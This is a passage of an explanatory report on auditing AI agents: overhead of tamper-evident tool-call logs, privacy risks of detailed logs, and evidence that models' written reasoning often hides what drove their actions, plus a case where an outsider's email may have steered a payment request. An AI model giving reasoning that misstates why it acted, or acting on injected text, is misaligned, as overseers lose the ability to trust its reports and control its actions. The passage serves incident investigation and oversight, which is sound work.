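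Better recording needn't slow agents down much. Nian and colleagues report that checking each tool call and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Some of these researchers built the program that did the checking and recording, and the figure doesn't account for installing it or for storing and reviewing the records.

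Detailed logs also create a privacy risk, because they may contain customers' messages or credentials. An attacker who reached them could gain as much as the thieves who searched Salesforce support tickets in the Drift case. The company can remove secrets, restrict access and delete entries after a set period, but it should check that investigators can still answer important questions. If a supplier won't provide the necessary records, the company can give that supplier's agent fewer permissions.

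### When logged reasoning doesn't explain an action

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log agents' reasoning along with their inputs, tool calls and results. However, a model's written reasoning may not show why it acted. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models that relied on hints mentioned them less than 20% of the time. In a *Project Ariadne* (2026) test, researchers made an agent accept a premise denying that humans cause climate change, but its final answer barely changed. Chu warns that audits based on written reasoning are unsound if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer.

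*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a model's written reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to do the task. An investigator can use the reasoning as a lead but usually can't tell from the text alone whether it is faithful in a given case.

The reconstruction figure should therefore depend on records other than the model's own explanation of its actions: what the agent received, which tools it called, the values it sent, whose permissions it used and what changed. Software that the agent can't alter should write these records. They may show that a bank account number first appeared in an outsider's email and then in the agent's payment request. That would show that an outsider's text reached a payment tool and that nothing stopped the request, though it wouldn't prove that the email caused the payment.

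Agent-BOM's question about what triggered an action is the hardest to answer, because the graph includes the model's stated reasoning. Investigators can test a suspected cause by replaying the task several times with and without the suspicious text. But when Yun and colleagues tried this on the one incident that qualified, the agent didn't repeat the harmful action in any of the four runs, two with the text and two without, so an honest incident report would list the cause as unknown.
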